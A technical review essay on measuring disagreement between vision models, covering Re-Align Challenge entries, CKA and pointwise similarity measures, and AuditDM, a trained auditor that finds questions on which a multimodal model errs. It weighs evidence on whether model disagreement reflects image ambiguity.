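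This fits the view that CKA on varied images mostly measures agreement about categories, but the contest was not a controlled test of model size. The winning networks are also all convolutional or nearly so, and VGG11, one of the 20, has about 133 million parameters, five times as many as ResNet-50. Isolating the effect of capacity would require training the same design at several sizes on the same data.

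The Blue Team results suggest that a Red Team score, an average over 141 models, depends on the models in the pool as well as the images. The same 1,000 dog photographs would probably have scored lower if the organisers had filled the pool with small convolutional networks, and higher if they had included more transformers.

Some images seem to divide models more generally. Hosseini and colleagues left out each of their four models in turn and tested whether divergence among the other three predicted how far the omitted model deviated on each image. The correlations were positive but modest, between 0.21 and 0.43.

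### Scoring the images one by one

Unlike the winners, the SSDE team scored each image by itself and then used the scores to assemble a set, without restricting it to one kind of object.

For each image, they reduced every model's features to a vector of 256 numbers and measured the average angle between the models' vectors, although these numbers do not generally correspond from one model to another. The image's score also included a second term, which was larger when the vectors pointed in many different directions. Submitting the 1,000 highest-scoring images earned 0.4782 in the challenge.

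The team found that such a list tends to contain near-duplicates. In the next run, they picked images one at a time and lowered a candidate's score if it was similar to an image already chosen. Two images counted as similar if the models disagreed about them in similar ways, whatever the pictures showed. This raised the result to 0.5099.

The third run used a small neural network trained to measure the resemblance between patterns of disagreement, and reached a score of 0.5409. The last run fixed the mixture at 700 images from ObjectNet and 300 from ImageNet, and reached 0.5447. Both runs also used a stronger penalty for resemblance, so it isn't clear how much the trained network and the fixed mixture contributed.

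The images with the highest individual scores made the worst of the four sets. This can happen because CKA depends on relations between images. If a set contains 200 almost identical photographs of a spoon, every model will place them close together and away from the rest. This shared grouping raises the CKA similarity between models, even if each photograph had a high score for disagreement.

The best SSDE score was only 0.01 below the winning score and within 0.003 of the winners' earlier submission. It would have ranked fourth on 26 February, but it isn't in the top ten that the winners copied from the leaderboard that day. A high score evidently doesn't require restricting the images to one broad category. ObjectNet may have helped, since models that often fail to recognise its objects have less category structure in common.

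It is also hard to tell how much of the winning score came from using dog images and how much from searching for the right ones, because the winners don't report a score for 1,000 randomly chosen dog images. Neither entry reports a score for 1,000 images chosen at random from the whole collection.

### Neither ambiguous nor misclassified, as far as anyone has shown

The organisers highlighted the winning entry for making possible a "more meaningful comparison of representations". That description is reasonable, since the method stops broad categories from dominating CKA. But it concerns the comparison of models, and readers can learn little from it about the photographs.

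The winners did not show their 1,000 photographs to people. Many people would struggle to name the breeds, but not knowing dog breeds doesn't make a photograph ambiguous. The four dogs in the worked example are clear, yet they produce the lowest possible CKA because one model groups them by background and the other by view.

Set-level selection can be part of a study with people. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) optimised sets of face pairs so that six models would make conflicting predictions about which faces look alike, to find out which models best match the similarity that people perceive. People's judgments can settle that question because the models predict those judgments. A Re-Align score includes no prediction about people that a similar experiment could test.

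The winning entry also doesn't report how many of the photographs the models misclassified, or how often they gave different labels. Neither can be inferred from a low CKA. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), linear CKA can fall towards zero even for two networks that compute the same function, just because one has duplicate features.

Duplicating features can lower the score even when two models contain the same information. Suppose both models now record the background and the view, but model A has 100 copies of the background feature and one of the view feature, while model B has the reverse. Their CKA on the four dogs is about 0.02, yet a final layer could use either model's features to give the same answers.

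There is some evidence that models with dissimilar features also tend to differ in accuracy. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, pairs of models with low CKA tended to differ more in accuracy. On ImageNet as a whole, the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar features.

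A set of dog images is more like the flower images than like ImageNet as a whole, so part of the divergence in the winning set may come from some models being worse than others at telling dog breeds apart. But Ciernik and colleagues compared pairs of models over whole datasets, so their result can't show which photographs the weaker model gets wrong.

For individual images, the link between model disagreement and error appears to be weak. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) found the 50 reference images most similar to each photograph according to each of three models, and counted how many the models had in common. They compared this overlap with the errors of a simple classifier built on one of the models. Photographs with less overlap tended to have larger errors, but the average rank correlation over nine datasets was only 0.18, and it was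 0.16 on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

The team could fairly easily check whether the winning photographs cause mistakes, because ImageNet already has a breed label for each one. They would need only the models' predictions and some allowance for wrong labels. Checking whether any of the photographs are ambiguous would require people who know dog breeds well.

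## Does disagreement between similar models show that an image is ambiguous?

*Maximally Disagreeing Images*, a Red Team entry in the Re-Align Challenge, looks for photographs on which models disagree and gives extra weight to disagreements between models with similar representations. It argues that these disagreements are "more likely to reflect genuine ambiguity in the image content" than to reflect incidental differences in architecture.

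If this claim is right, a computer could find ambiguous images without asking anyone about them. The claim is one sentence in the entry's discussion, and Re-Align published the entry after a "light review process", so it is best read as a plausible hypothesis. Other researchers' results are relevant to it.

### How the entry chose its images

The team worked in six steps, using only ImageNet's validation images:

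1. They ran the challenge's models on the images, after resizing and cropping each image to 224 by 224 pixels, and recorded the features.
2. They computed CKA between models on 2,048 of the images. Starting with the model that had the lowest average CKA with the rest, they kept adding the model least like those already in the set, until they had 20.
3. For each of the 20 models, they reduced every image's features to 16 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the images vary most and records where each image lies along them. They did the same with 32 and 64 numbers.
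4. They gave each image a disagreement score at each of these three sizes.
5. They converted the scores into ranks and averaged each image's three ranks.
6. From the 5,000 images with the highest averages, they picked 1,000 one at a time. The disagreement score counted for 70% of each choice, and distance from the images already picked counted for 30%.

The score in the fourth step is

score(x) = Σ w(i, j) × (1 − cos(v_i(x), v_j(x)))

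The sum runs over all pairs of models i and j, and v_i(x) is model i's list of numbers for image x. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the cosine distance in brackets ranges from 0 to 2. The weight w(i, j) is the pair's normalised CKA. The same cosine distance should count about five times as much for a pair with a CKA of 0.5 as for a pair with a CKA of 0.1.

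### Why similarity might matter

Many differences between models are unrelated to any particular photograph. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a ResNet-50 with models that had similar accuracy but increasingly different training. They counted the images that exactly one model in each pair classified correctly. This number was lowest for retrained copies of the same network, rose with different training settings, rose further with different architectures and training objectives, and was highest with different training data.

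The models also had different strengths. A version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. If they disagree about a snake, the obvious explanation is that ResNet-50 is better at recognizing snakes. Two networks with the same training data and similar features don't differ in this general way. If they nearly always agree but disagree about one photograph, it is reasonable to suspect that the photograph is unusual.

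This argument gives a good reason to rule out general differences in design as the explanation for a disagreement. But ruling them out makes every remaining explanation more likely, and ambiguity is only one of those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two very different models disagree on 100 images. General differences in design explain 60 of the disagreements, chance differences in training explain 25 on images that people find clear, and ambiguity explains 15. Comparing only similar models removes the 60. Ambiguity then explains 15 of the remaining 40, or 37.5%, and chance explains 62.5%. The argument for ambiguity therefore depends on how often similar models disagree on images that people find clear.

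### Copies of one model disagree too

The most similar models to compare are copies of one network trained in the same way. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a ResNet on ImageNet ten times. Every copy was about 76% accurate, but two copies gave different top labels on 15.2% of the images. On CIFAR-10, where the copies were 94% accurate, two copies disagreed on 5.7% of the images.

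They also looked for the sources of this disagreement, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Copies normally disagreed on about 8% of images. Giving them the same starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, while showing them the training images in the same order made almost no difference by itself. Doing both produced identical copies on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor they still disagreed on 3.7% of images because its calculations vary slightly from run to run.

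Retraining can also change which visual concepts a network uses. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) describes networks that shared the same pre-training and were then trained with different random seeds to recognise birds. Their average similarity was about 0.89, compared with 0.80 for networks with different pre-training, so changing the seed had a smaller effect than changing the pre-training.

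Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not show the disputed images to people, but they did compare the models' answers with the recorded labels. On ImageNet, a second copy gave a different label for 5.9% of the images that the first copy got right and 44.8% of those it got wrong, so exactly one copy matched the recorded label in about 59% of the disagreements. On CIFAR-10, the share was about 86%. Some of the recorded labels are wrong or incomplete, particularly in ImageNet, so these shares are not rates of model error. But CIFAR-10's classes seldom overlap, and many of the disagreements there are probably due to a mistake by one copy.

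Two copies of a model are most likely to disagree on an image near a decision boundary, where two labels have almost the same probability. A copy's margin is the gap in probability between its two most probable labels. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two copies can give different top labels only if their probabilities differ by more than the smaller of their margins. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) depicts the disputed images as lying between the two copies' decision boundaries.

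An image in that region may be ambiguous, like the shore that could belong to a lake or the sea, or it may be clear to people, like the bat. The network's uncertainty may not show which, as Wei and colleagues found with digits.

Some disagreement between copies is normal even when training has gone well. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that test accuracy must vary somewhat between runs if the runs, taken together, are well calibrated. But calibration concerns what the networks can work out from an image, and people may be able to work out more.

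Two similar models can also agree about an image that is ambiguous. If both have learned that a certain shape could be a 4 or a 9, they may represent it in the same way and split their probability between the two digits in the same proportions.

### A reference set with few similar models

Even if the argument were sound, the entry would be a poor test of it, because the team wanted to emphasise disagreements between similar models but had chosen the 20 models to be as dissimilar as possible. The average CKA over the 190 pairs was 0.087, with most pairs below 0.15 and only a few above 0.4. Retrained copies of one network typically score above 0.9.

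Weighting the pairs cannot correct this. Suppose ten of the 190 pairs had a CKA of 0.5. The CKA values of all the pairs add up to about 16.5 (190 × 0.087), so if the weights are proportional to CKA, those ten pairs would receive 30% of the total weight. The other 180 pairs, with an average CKA of about 0.06, would receive 70%. Most of an image's score would still come from models with very little in common, and the team's argument does not support treating their disagreements as signs of ambiguity.

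An average of 0.087 is also surprisingly low. Even the winning team's unexpectedly dissimilar set of 20 vision transformers never averaged below 0.39, although the team measured it on other images. One possible reason is that a search for the least similar models can favour models that aren't working properly. A network that receives images in the wrong format may produce poor features unlike any other model's, and the search would then pick it early. The team gave every model 224-pixel images with the same normalisation, although some of the challenge's models expect other sizes. The entry has no check for this problem.

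### Numbers that do not correspond

A more basic problem is that the score, like the SSDE team's, compares one model's feature values directly with another's, although the features of different models do not generally correspond. The entry describes no step that aligns them.

Suppose model A has two features, which are (2, 1) for one photograph and (2, −1) for another. If model B has identical features, CKA is 1 and the cosine distance between the models is 0 for both photographs. Now rotate model B's features by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x):

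| | Model A | Model B after rotation | Cosine distance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| Second photograph | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Dot product of the two photographs | 3 | 3 | |

The photographs have the same relation to each other in both models, so CKA is still 1. But for the first photograph, the dot product of the two models' vectors is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so the cosine distance has gone from 0 to 1. The score would include this as a large disagreement, weighted heavily because the models are so similar.

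With only two features, a rotation changes every image's distance by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect the ranking, but with 16 or more, it generally changes some images' distances more than others.

PCA solves part of this problem. If one model's features are a rotated copy of another's, PCA finds the same directions in both and lists them in the same order, starting with the one along which the images vary most. But PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive. Suppose two models' PCA coordinates differ only in these signs, and model A's coordinates are (2, 1) for one photograph and (1, 2) for another. If the software reverses the first direction in model B, the cosine distance between the two models' coordinates is 1.6 for the first photograph and 0.4 for the second. If it reverses the second direction instead, the distances are 0.4 and 1.6. Which photograph looks more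 disputed is therefore a scoring artefact that depends on the software's arbitrary choice of signs.

PCA helps even less when the models are not rotated copies of each other. The third principal component might mainly separate indoor from outdoor scenes in one model and front from side views in another, but the cosine would still compare them. The final step has a similar weakness because it measures distances between images using an average of the models' features.

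The entry's own results give some reason to think that the arbitrary signs of PCA components affected the scores. The first 16 numbers from a 32-number PCA should be nearly the same as those from a 16-number PCA, so an image's scores at the two sizes should be similar. But the rank correlations between sizes were near zero, apart from about 0.15 between 16 and 64. The team concluded that each size captures a different aspect of disagreement, so they averaged the ranks. Arbitrary signs seem at least as likely an explanation, because the software ran a separate randomised calculation for each size and the signs could differ each time.

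The top 1,000 images had average ranks from about 47,000 down to 37,000, out of 50,000. If the three rankings had agreed, none of the 5,000 candidates could have averaged below 45,000. With three random rankings, the candidates' averages would go down to about 36,000.

### Comparing one image across models

Several groups have developed measures for individual images that avoid the problem of mismatched coordinates. Ma and colleagues write that comparing different models' features directly is "generally not meaningful". The relations between images are more stable, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) reports that the angles between images' features are preserved across training runs even though the coordinates vary.

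Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, use this in a measure called Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment (PNKA). For each model, they list how similar image i is to every image in the set, which gives row i of the model's Gram matrix. They then take the cosine between the two models' rows:

PNKA(i) = cos(K_i, L_i)

Here K_i is the row from one model and L_i is the row from the other. Rotating either model's features leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so PNKA would be 1 for both photographs in the rotation example. But PNKA still depends on the rest of the set. Photograph 1 in the earlier CKA example, which shows a dog, would have a PNKA of 0.94 if the set contained dogs and cars but 0 if it contained only dogs.

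Kolling and colleagues applied the measure to pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights, which is much closer to what the Red Team's argument requires than a set of 20 dissimilar models. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were very similar overall, but about 710 of the 10,000 test images had a PNKA below 0.85. The networks disagreed most often about the labels of these images, most of which were misclassified. When they deliberately altered a tenth of the test images, Kolling and colleagues found that those images also had lower scores.

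Disagreement between similar models was therefore a sign of misclassification and of unfamiliar images. Some of the 710 images may also be ambiguous, since an ambiguous image is easy to misclassify, but Kolling and colleagues did not ask people about them.

Ma and colleagues, who instead compare each image's nearest neighbours, also trained a small network to predict the overlap between models from the features of just one of them. Given only CLIP's features, the network could partly predict how well three other models agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.58). Something about the image therefore contributes to representational divergence, so it isn't all random variation between models. This supports part of the Red Team's argument, but the image could be ambiguous, untypical of its class or just difficult.

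Another solution is to align the models' features before comparing them. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, start with the average of all the models' features and rotate each model's features to match it as closely as possible. They then recompute the average and repeat until it stops changing. They fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet images and used them to compare 21 classifiers on another 5,000. When they took an image's rotated features from one model and searched for the nearest match in another model's, they found the same image 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.02% by chance.

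With the models in a common frame, Saha and colleagues scored each image by the average cosine similarity between the models. They did this for many groups of models, some with a single architecture and some deliberately mixed. The scores were highly correlated between groups, so the images on which similar models disagreed were mostly the same ones on which dissimilar models disagreed. This is a problem for the Red Team's argument, because if both kinds of comparison pick out much the same images, giving more weight to similar models can't do much to separate ambiguous images from the rest.

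Saha and colleagues thought the images with the least agreement often looked ambiguous, cluttered or atypical, which fits the Red Team's claim better. But when they compared the scores with human data for THINGS, a collection of photographs of objects, they found no significant relationship. The human data included nameability, which reflects how consistently people give an object the same name. Saha and colleagues conclude that their score has more to do with what is difficult for models than with human perception.

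This is the most direct evidence against the claim, but it isn't strong. THINGS consists of high-quality photographs of individual objects, so it may contain few images that people would read in different ways. The researchers also used rotations fitted on ImageNet, and in their own tests the scores became unreliable for categories missing from the fitting data. Many of the 1,854 kinds of object in THINGS are not ImageNet classes.

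### Asking people

The Red Team entry includes no human check. The closest one is in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), which compares ordinary networks with pruned versions that have had many of their connections removed. It picks out images for which the most common label differed between the two groups. Using many networks in each group reduces the influence of chance in any one training run. Then 85 volunteers examined 1,230 ImageNet images, some disputed and some not, without knowing which were which.

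Images with several objects were overrepresented among the disputed ones, and these are often ambiguous. So were images with wrong labels, corrupted images, abstract depictions and images that required fine distinctions between classes. A split between similar models can evidently indicate ambiguity, but it can also indicate a label error or an image that is merely hard. The study doesn't include splits between dissimilar models, so it can't show whether splits between similar models are more likely to indicate ambiguity.

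An experiment on that question would need pairs of models with about the same accuracy, ranging from retrained copies to networks with different designs and training data. Researchers could measure divergence with PNKA or after alignment, then select images on which similar pairs diverge and images on which only dissimilar pairs do, with the same mix of classes in both groups. People would label all the images without knowing which group each came from, and they would need the option to give several answers or none. Each image would also need far more answers than the six or so that Wei and colleagues collected.

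If the Red Team's claim is right, people should disagree more about images that split similar models than about images that split dissimilar ones. If people disagree equally about both groups of images, the similarity of the models adds no information about ambiguity.

The researchers would also have to average over many training runs, and changing only the random seed might not be enough. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), combining several networks did not consistently reduce the disagreement caused by training on different samples of data, although those tests used scientific datasets, not photographs. It could also be hard to find enough images on which only dissimilar models disagree, because the scores matched closely across groups in the study by Saha and colleagues.

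## AuditDM: training a model to find questions on which one multimodal model departs from the rest

Liu, Mao and colleagues at Google and Johns Hopkins University built AuditDM, which they described in *Differences That Matter* (2025) and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Unlike the Red Team entries in the Re-Align Challenge, AuditDM compares models' answers instead of their features, and its developers checked 1,000 disagreements by hand.

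AuditDM trains one multimodal model, the auditor, to write questions that a second model, the target, answers differently from other models. The auditor can ask something new about a photograph or have the photograph altered, so the method doesn't depend on disagreements that already exist in a collection of photographs. Each disagreement is therefore about an image and a question together, and a vague question can create as much ambiguity as an unclear image.

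### The disagreement reward

The auditor is a copy of Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google. Given a photograph, the auditor can write a question about it. It can also write an instruction for editing the photograph, such as changing a skateboarder's shoes to red high-tops, or a caption for a slightly different scene. An image generator then produces the new picture.

Liu and colleagues compare two models by making one the target and the other the reference. To look for weaknesses in a single model, they use other models from the PaliGemma2, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL families as references and treat the consensus of those models as the correct answer.

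A program then checks whether the target's answer and the reference answer differ in meaning. The reward is 1 if they do, as with "two" and "three", and 0 if they don't, as with "two" and "2". The size of the difference doesn't matter, so the auditor gets the same reward when the target reads a clock as 11:30 instead of 11:55 as when it is hours off.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several of the auditor's attempts with each other. Attempt k has the reward s(k), and its advantage is

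A(k) = (s(k) − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group of attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the auditor makes eight attempts:

| Attempts that cause disagreement | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
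|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | (none) |

A rare success changes the auditor more than a common one, and the auditor learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. Training lasts 1,000 steps and changes only the auditor, not the target or reference models.

The reward does not depend on whether the target was wrong. In one published example of a failure, PaliGemma2-3B answered the question "What is the overall mood conveyed by the image?" with "quiet", and PaliGemma2-28B answered "happy". The auditor gets the same reward for that question as for one about the number of plates on a table, so it could in principle learn to write vague questions instead of hard ones.

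### Two assumptions about the group

Liu and colleagues rely on two assumptions to get from disagreement to error:

- If the reference models agree on an answer, the question probably makes sense and the image probably contains the answer.
- The target is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong.

The assumption about answerable questions is plausible, since several models are unlikely to give the same answer to a meaningless question. But an answerable question can have more than one good answer. If all the reference models call a scene "happy" and the target calls it "quiet", both assumptions can hold even though the target has made no mistake.

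The assumption that the group is seldom wrong when it disagrees with the target requires more of the models. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which covers language models that write software, warns that agreement is weak evidence of correctness because models share training data, whereas disagreement is strong evidence that something "deserves a look". AuditDM uses disagreement to find questions, but it also uses agreement within the group to decide which answer is right.

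### One dissenter or a scattered split

Suppose five models, including the target, count the plates in a photograph. If the target answers "three" and the other four answer "two", only the target disagrees with the consensus. If all five answers differ, there is no consensus to compare the target with.

Cheung and colleagues measured agreement on ImageNet as the share of model pairs that give the same answer. With five models, this score is 0.6 when four agree and one differs, and 0 when all five give different answers. A search for the lowest agreement would therefore pick the cases with five different answers first. AuditDM looks for cases where one model differs from the rest, so the two searches should find quite different images even in the same collection.

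When one model disagrees with the rest and the rest agree with each other, that is better evidence that the one model is wrong. The others could only be wrong if they all made the same mistake, and independent mistakes on an open-ended question would usually differ. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, make this precise for one model that reads the same chart drawn in several styles. If no wrong answer makes up more than a third of the errors, any answer that makes up more than a third of all the readings must be right. The same arithmetic applies to the answers of several models.

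In practice, errors can be much less spread out. Khanbayov and Kurban found that on charts where the most common reading was wrong, a single wrong answer typically accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the errors. On a yes-or-no question it accounts for all of them, because there is only one wrong answer. Consensus is therefore weaker evidence for a question such as "Are the boys actively running?", another of AuditDM's published examples, than for "What time is shown on the clock?"

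A scattered split is better evidence about the question than about any one model. The question may be open to interpretation, like the one about mood, or too hard for all of the models, like one that requires reading small print on a distant bus. AuditDM passes over both kinds. With only one reference model, it can't distinguish a scattered split from one model departing from the rest, because in either case it has only two differing answers.

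### How often the search succeeded

Liu and colleagues tested the trained auditor on 20,000 image-question pairs from the VQAv2 collection. For each pair, the auditor produced a new pair, and the target model, PaliGemma2-3B, answered its question. Two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, supplied the correct answers, and people rechecked the cases where the two disagreed.

The target's answer contradicted the correct one on 91.1% of the trained auditor's pairs, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training. The untrained system was prompted to generate questions that vision models would find challenging, while the trained auditor was prompted only to generate a question answerable from the image, so the improvement must come from the training.

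Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were not among the reference models, so the auditor could not learn their particular mistakes. This makes the test more convincing than a count of disagreements with the reference models. However, each question had only one accepted answer, so if both judges answered "happy" and the target answered "quiet", the test recorded an error and no person reviewed it.

Two later projects trained a model to write hard questions without using a group's consensus. One of them, *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a stronger model as a verifier. The question writer earns a reward only if the verifier judges the question valid and the target model's answer wrong. A valid question must have an unambiguous answer. When the target was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it failed on 47.58% of the valid questions, compared with 32.20% when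 the question writer was prompted but not trained.

This result isn't directly comparable with AuditDM's 91.1% because the targets and images differ, but the stricter definition of success probably explains some of the gap. The validity check is still imperfect. People agreed with the model that did the final scoring on 80% of its validity judgments and 75% of its failure judgments.

Jain and colleagues also reward variety. When they removed that part of the reward, the failure rate rose to 66.70%, because the question writer kept reusing a few templates such as "How many...". AuditDM's reward doesn't include variety, so its success rate may partly reflect repeated use of the same weaknesses. But the auditor found more than 20 types of failure, which suggests it didn't settle on a single template.

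*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) classifies each answer as correct, incorrect or impossible to give from the image, and has no category for questions with two good answers. GPT-4o decides if it is confident and gives the same verdict at least four times out of five. Otherwise, a person decides. After four rounds of training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the generated questions had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%, and 7.75% of the questions were unanswerable.

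### What the manual check found

To test their assumptions, Liu and colleagues had the auditor produce 1,000 new pairs on which the target disagreed with the group, and checked the answers by hand. They counted 81.3% as target failures, 11.5% as ambiguous (both answers were acceptable), and 7.2% as unanswerable.

The check is good evidence that most of these disagreements were model errors. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error would typically shift the 81.3% by no more than two or three percentage points. The judgments are a larger source of doubt because the paper does not report how many people checked each pair or how often they agreed. A larger group might have disagreed about some pairs that one checker called a failure.

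The 81.3% also makes the 91.1% harder to interpret. If the same mix of outcomes applied to the earlier test, only 81.3% of the auditor's questions would have been clear failures, even if all of them had caused a disagreement. The share could be higher only if the target was also wrong on many questions where it agreed with the group. More likely, the 91.1% includes some ambiguous or unanswerable questions that the test counted as errors because it allowed only one answer to each.

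When a target and a group give different answers to an answerable question, each can be right or wrong, which makes four possible outcomes. The published table has rows for only some of them:

| Target | Group | Where the published results count it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Target failures (81.3%) |
| Right | Right | Ambiguous questions (11.5%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | With the unanswerable questions (7.2%) |
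| Right | Wrong | No separate row |

The third row of this table comes from the supplement to the conference version of *Differences That Matter*, which describes the 7.2% as "noise (shared failures or unanswerable)". The earlier version mentions only unanswerable questions.

The table has no row for cases where the target is correct and the group is wrong, which the second assumption holds to be rare. The check was supposed to test that assumption, so even a figure of zero would have been worth reporting. Since the three percentages add up to 100, either the checkers found no such cases or they counted them in another row. They could have counted them as ambiguous, because that row covers pairs on which the target is "still accurate despite disagreeing", though its definition adds that both answers can be considered correct.

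Even if the target model had been right and the group wrong on every pair labelled ambiguous or unanswerable, those cases would make up only 18.7% of the sample, and the 81.3% figure would not change.

The conference version of *Differences That Matter* also adds the ambiguous questions to the failures and describes the resulting 92.8% as training examples with correct labels. This describes the labels fairly, because the group's answer is acceptable in both cases. But 92.8% is not an error rate, because on an ambiguous question the training example replaces one defensible answer with another.

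### When the reference models share a mistake

The group can mislead an audit only if its members make the same mistake, which multimodal models often do. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) gave three such models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26% to 27%.

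On 134 questions, every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the official answer. Under AuditDM's assumptions, this agreement would count against the official answer. Degtiarev and colleagues instead flag these questions as possibly mislabeled and let human reviewers decide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or architecture, and also if they are more accurate. Two of AuditDM's three reference families, PaliGemma2 and Gemma3, come from Google, so they may share mistakes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that because of such overlap, 17 multimodal models from eight families carried only about as much information as 2.9 independent models would.

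More variety in the group may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p1 and p2, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

p1 p2 + ρ √(p1 (1 − p1) p2 (1 − p2))

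A more accurate group of models would probably help AuditDM more than a more varied one. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 1% of false statements. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found within families by one method, they would both accept 4.2%. With 0.26, the average across families, they would both accept 3.3%. Cutting both error rates to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the share further, to 2.0%. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the share of jointly accepted false statements only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by a second method the share rose slightly. Liu and colleagues also expect a more powerful group to raise the share of genuine failures.

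Whether the target shares the group's mistakes also matters for an audit. A target trained on similar data will often give the same wrong answer as the group, so no disagreement appears and the auditor gets no reward. Shared mistakes make it less likely that the target is right when the group is wrong, which supports the second assumption. They also mean that AuditDM, like any search for disagreement, misses errors common to all the models.

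### When the target is stronger than its references

A target that is better than its reference models should more often be right when it disagrees with them. On questions with one right answer, the group's accuracy minus the target's equals the share of questions on which only the group is right, minus the share on which only the target is right. If the group is 90% accurate and the target 70%, for example, only the group might be right on 22% of questions and only the target on 2%, a difference of 20 points. The group would then be right in eleven out of twelve disagreements where one side is right. If both are 90% accurate, each would be right in half of those disagreements.

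Bugaud provides a real example of the balanced case. On VQAv2, the best of the 17 models scored 86.3% and a weighted vote of all 17 scored 86.7%. The majority was wrong and the best model right on 2.5% of the questions, which lowered the vote's accuracy by about 2.0 points relative to that model. The vote gained about 2.2 points on questions the best model got wrong. So when the best model differed from the vote, it was almost as likely to be right as wrong. A unanimous group would probably be more reliable than this vote, which didn't require unanimity.

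Liu and colleagues audited PaliGemma2-28B using the weaker PaliGemma2-3B as the reference. They report that the larger model is worse at counting and recognising colours, and more often reports objects that aren't there. With a single weaker reference, there is no consensus to compare against, so disagreement alone gives no reason to think the larger model is the one that is wrong.

Some of the edited images offer better evidence. In one case, both models count two people in the original image. After an edit replaces a man's tie with a scarf, the 3B model still counts two, but the 28B model counts one. The scarf doesn't change the number of people, so the 28B model's answer should have stayed the same, whether or not the 3B model is reliable. This assumes the editing software changed nothing else.

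Other examples are less clear. One edit gives a skateboarder bright red high-top sneakers, and the 28B model then says his socks are red, not black. High-tops can cover socks, so the edit may have removed the evidence for the right answer.

The same difficulty can arise as an audit proceeds. To improve Gemma3-4B, Liu and colleagues trained it on the auditor's examples, trained new auditors against the improved model, and repeated the process. Each round brings the target closer to its reference models, so the share of disagreements on which the target is right should grow. They report one manual check, not one for each round.

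A stronger target also affects the two kinds of reward differently. With the verifier used by Jain and colleagues, the failure rate fell from 47.58% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 29.37% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. An auditor rewarded for disagreement could still succeed against a stronger target by finding questions that the reference models get wrong.

### What the training gains add

Training on the auditor's examples raised PaliGemma2-3B's score on AI2D, a test about diagrams, from 76.0% to 85.3%, above the 28B version's 84.6%. It also improved Gemma3-4B on all eight general tests that Liu and colleagues used. The table gives averages over the seven tests with comparable scales.

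| Version of Gemma3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 |
| Trained on the same images without the auditor | 59.7 |
| Trained on AuditDM's examples | 64.5 |

In the version without the auditor, an untrained Gemma3-4B wrote questions for the images that had none. That version gained 0.9 points, while the AuditDM version gained 5.6, so extra training on the selected images explains little of the improvement.

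The gains are indirect evidence that the group's answers were mostly right, because training on mostly wrong answers should have lowered the scores. But training on consensus labels can also reduce accuracy, as it did in all five runs when Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most common readings of redrawn charts. AuditDM's labels come from other models, some of them larger than the target, so they give the target something new to learn.

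But this could also explain the gains, because a small model can improve by copying the answers of better models, even on questions it would have got right or that have several good answers. The control doesn't rule this out, because it used different questions and no altered images. A more informative control would have the same reference group answer an equal number of ordinary questions about the same images. If AuditDM's examples still did better, the advantage would have to come from the choice of questions or from the altered images.

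Some of the auditor's examples made the target model worse. On RefCOCO, which asks a model to locate an object in a picture, scores fell as Liu and colleagues added examples with new questions or newly generated images. They attribute this to the difficulty of getting accurate answers for such examples. Newly generated images also lowered scores on AI2D, probably because the image generator draws poor diagrams. But new questions about the existing diagrams raised the AI2D score from 74.7% to 78.2%.

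## Do models disagree where people do? Tests on CIFAR-10H and FER+

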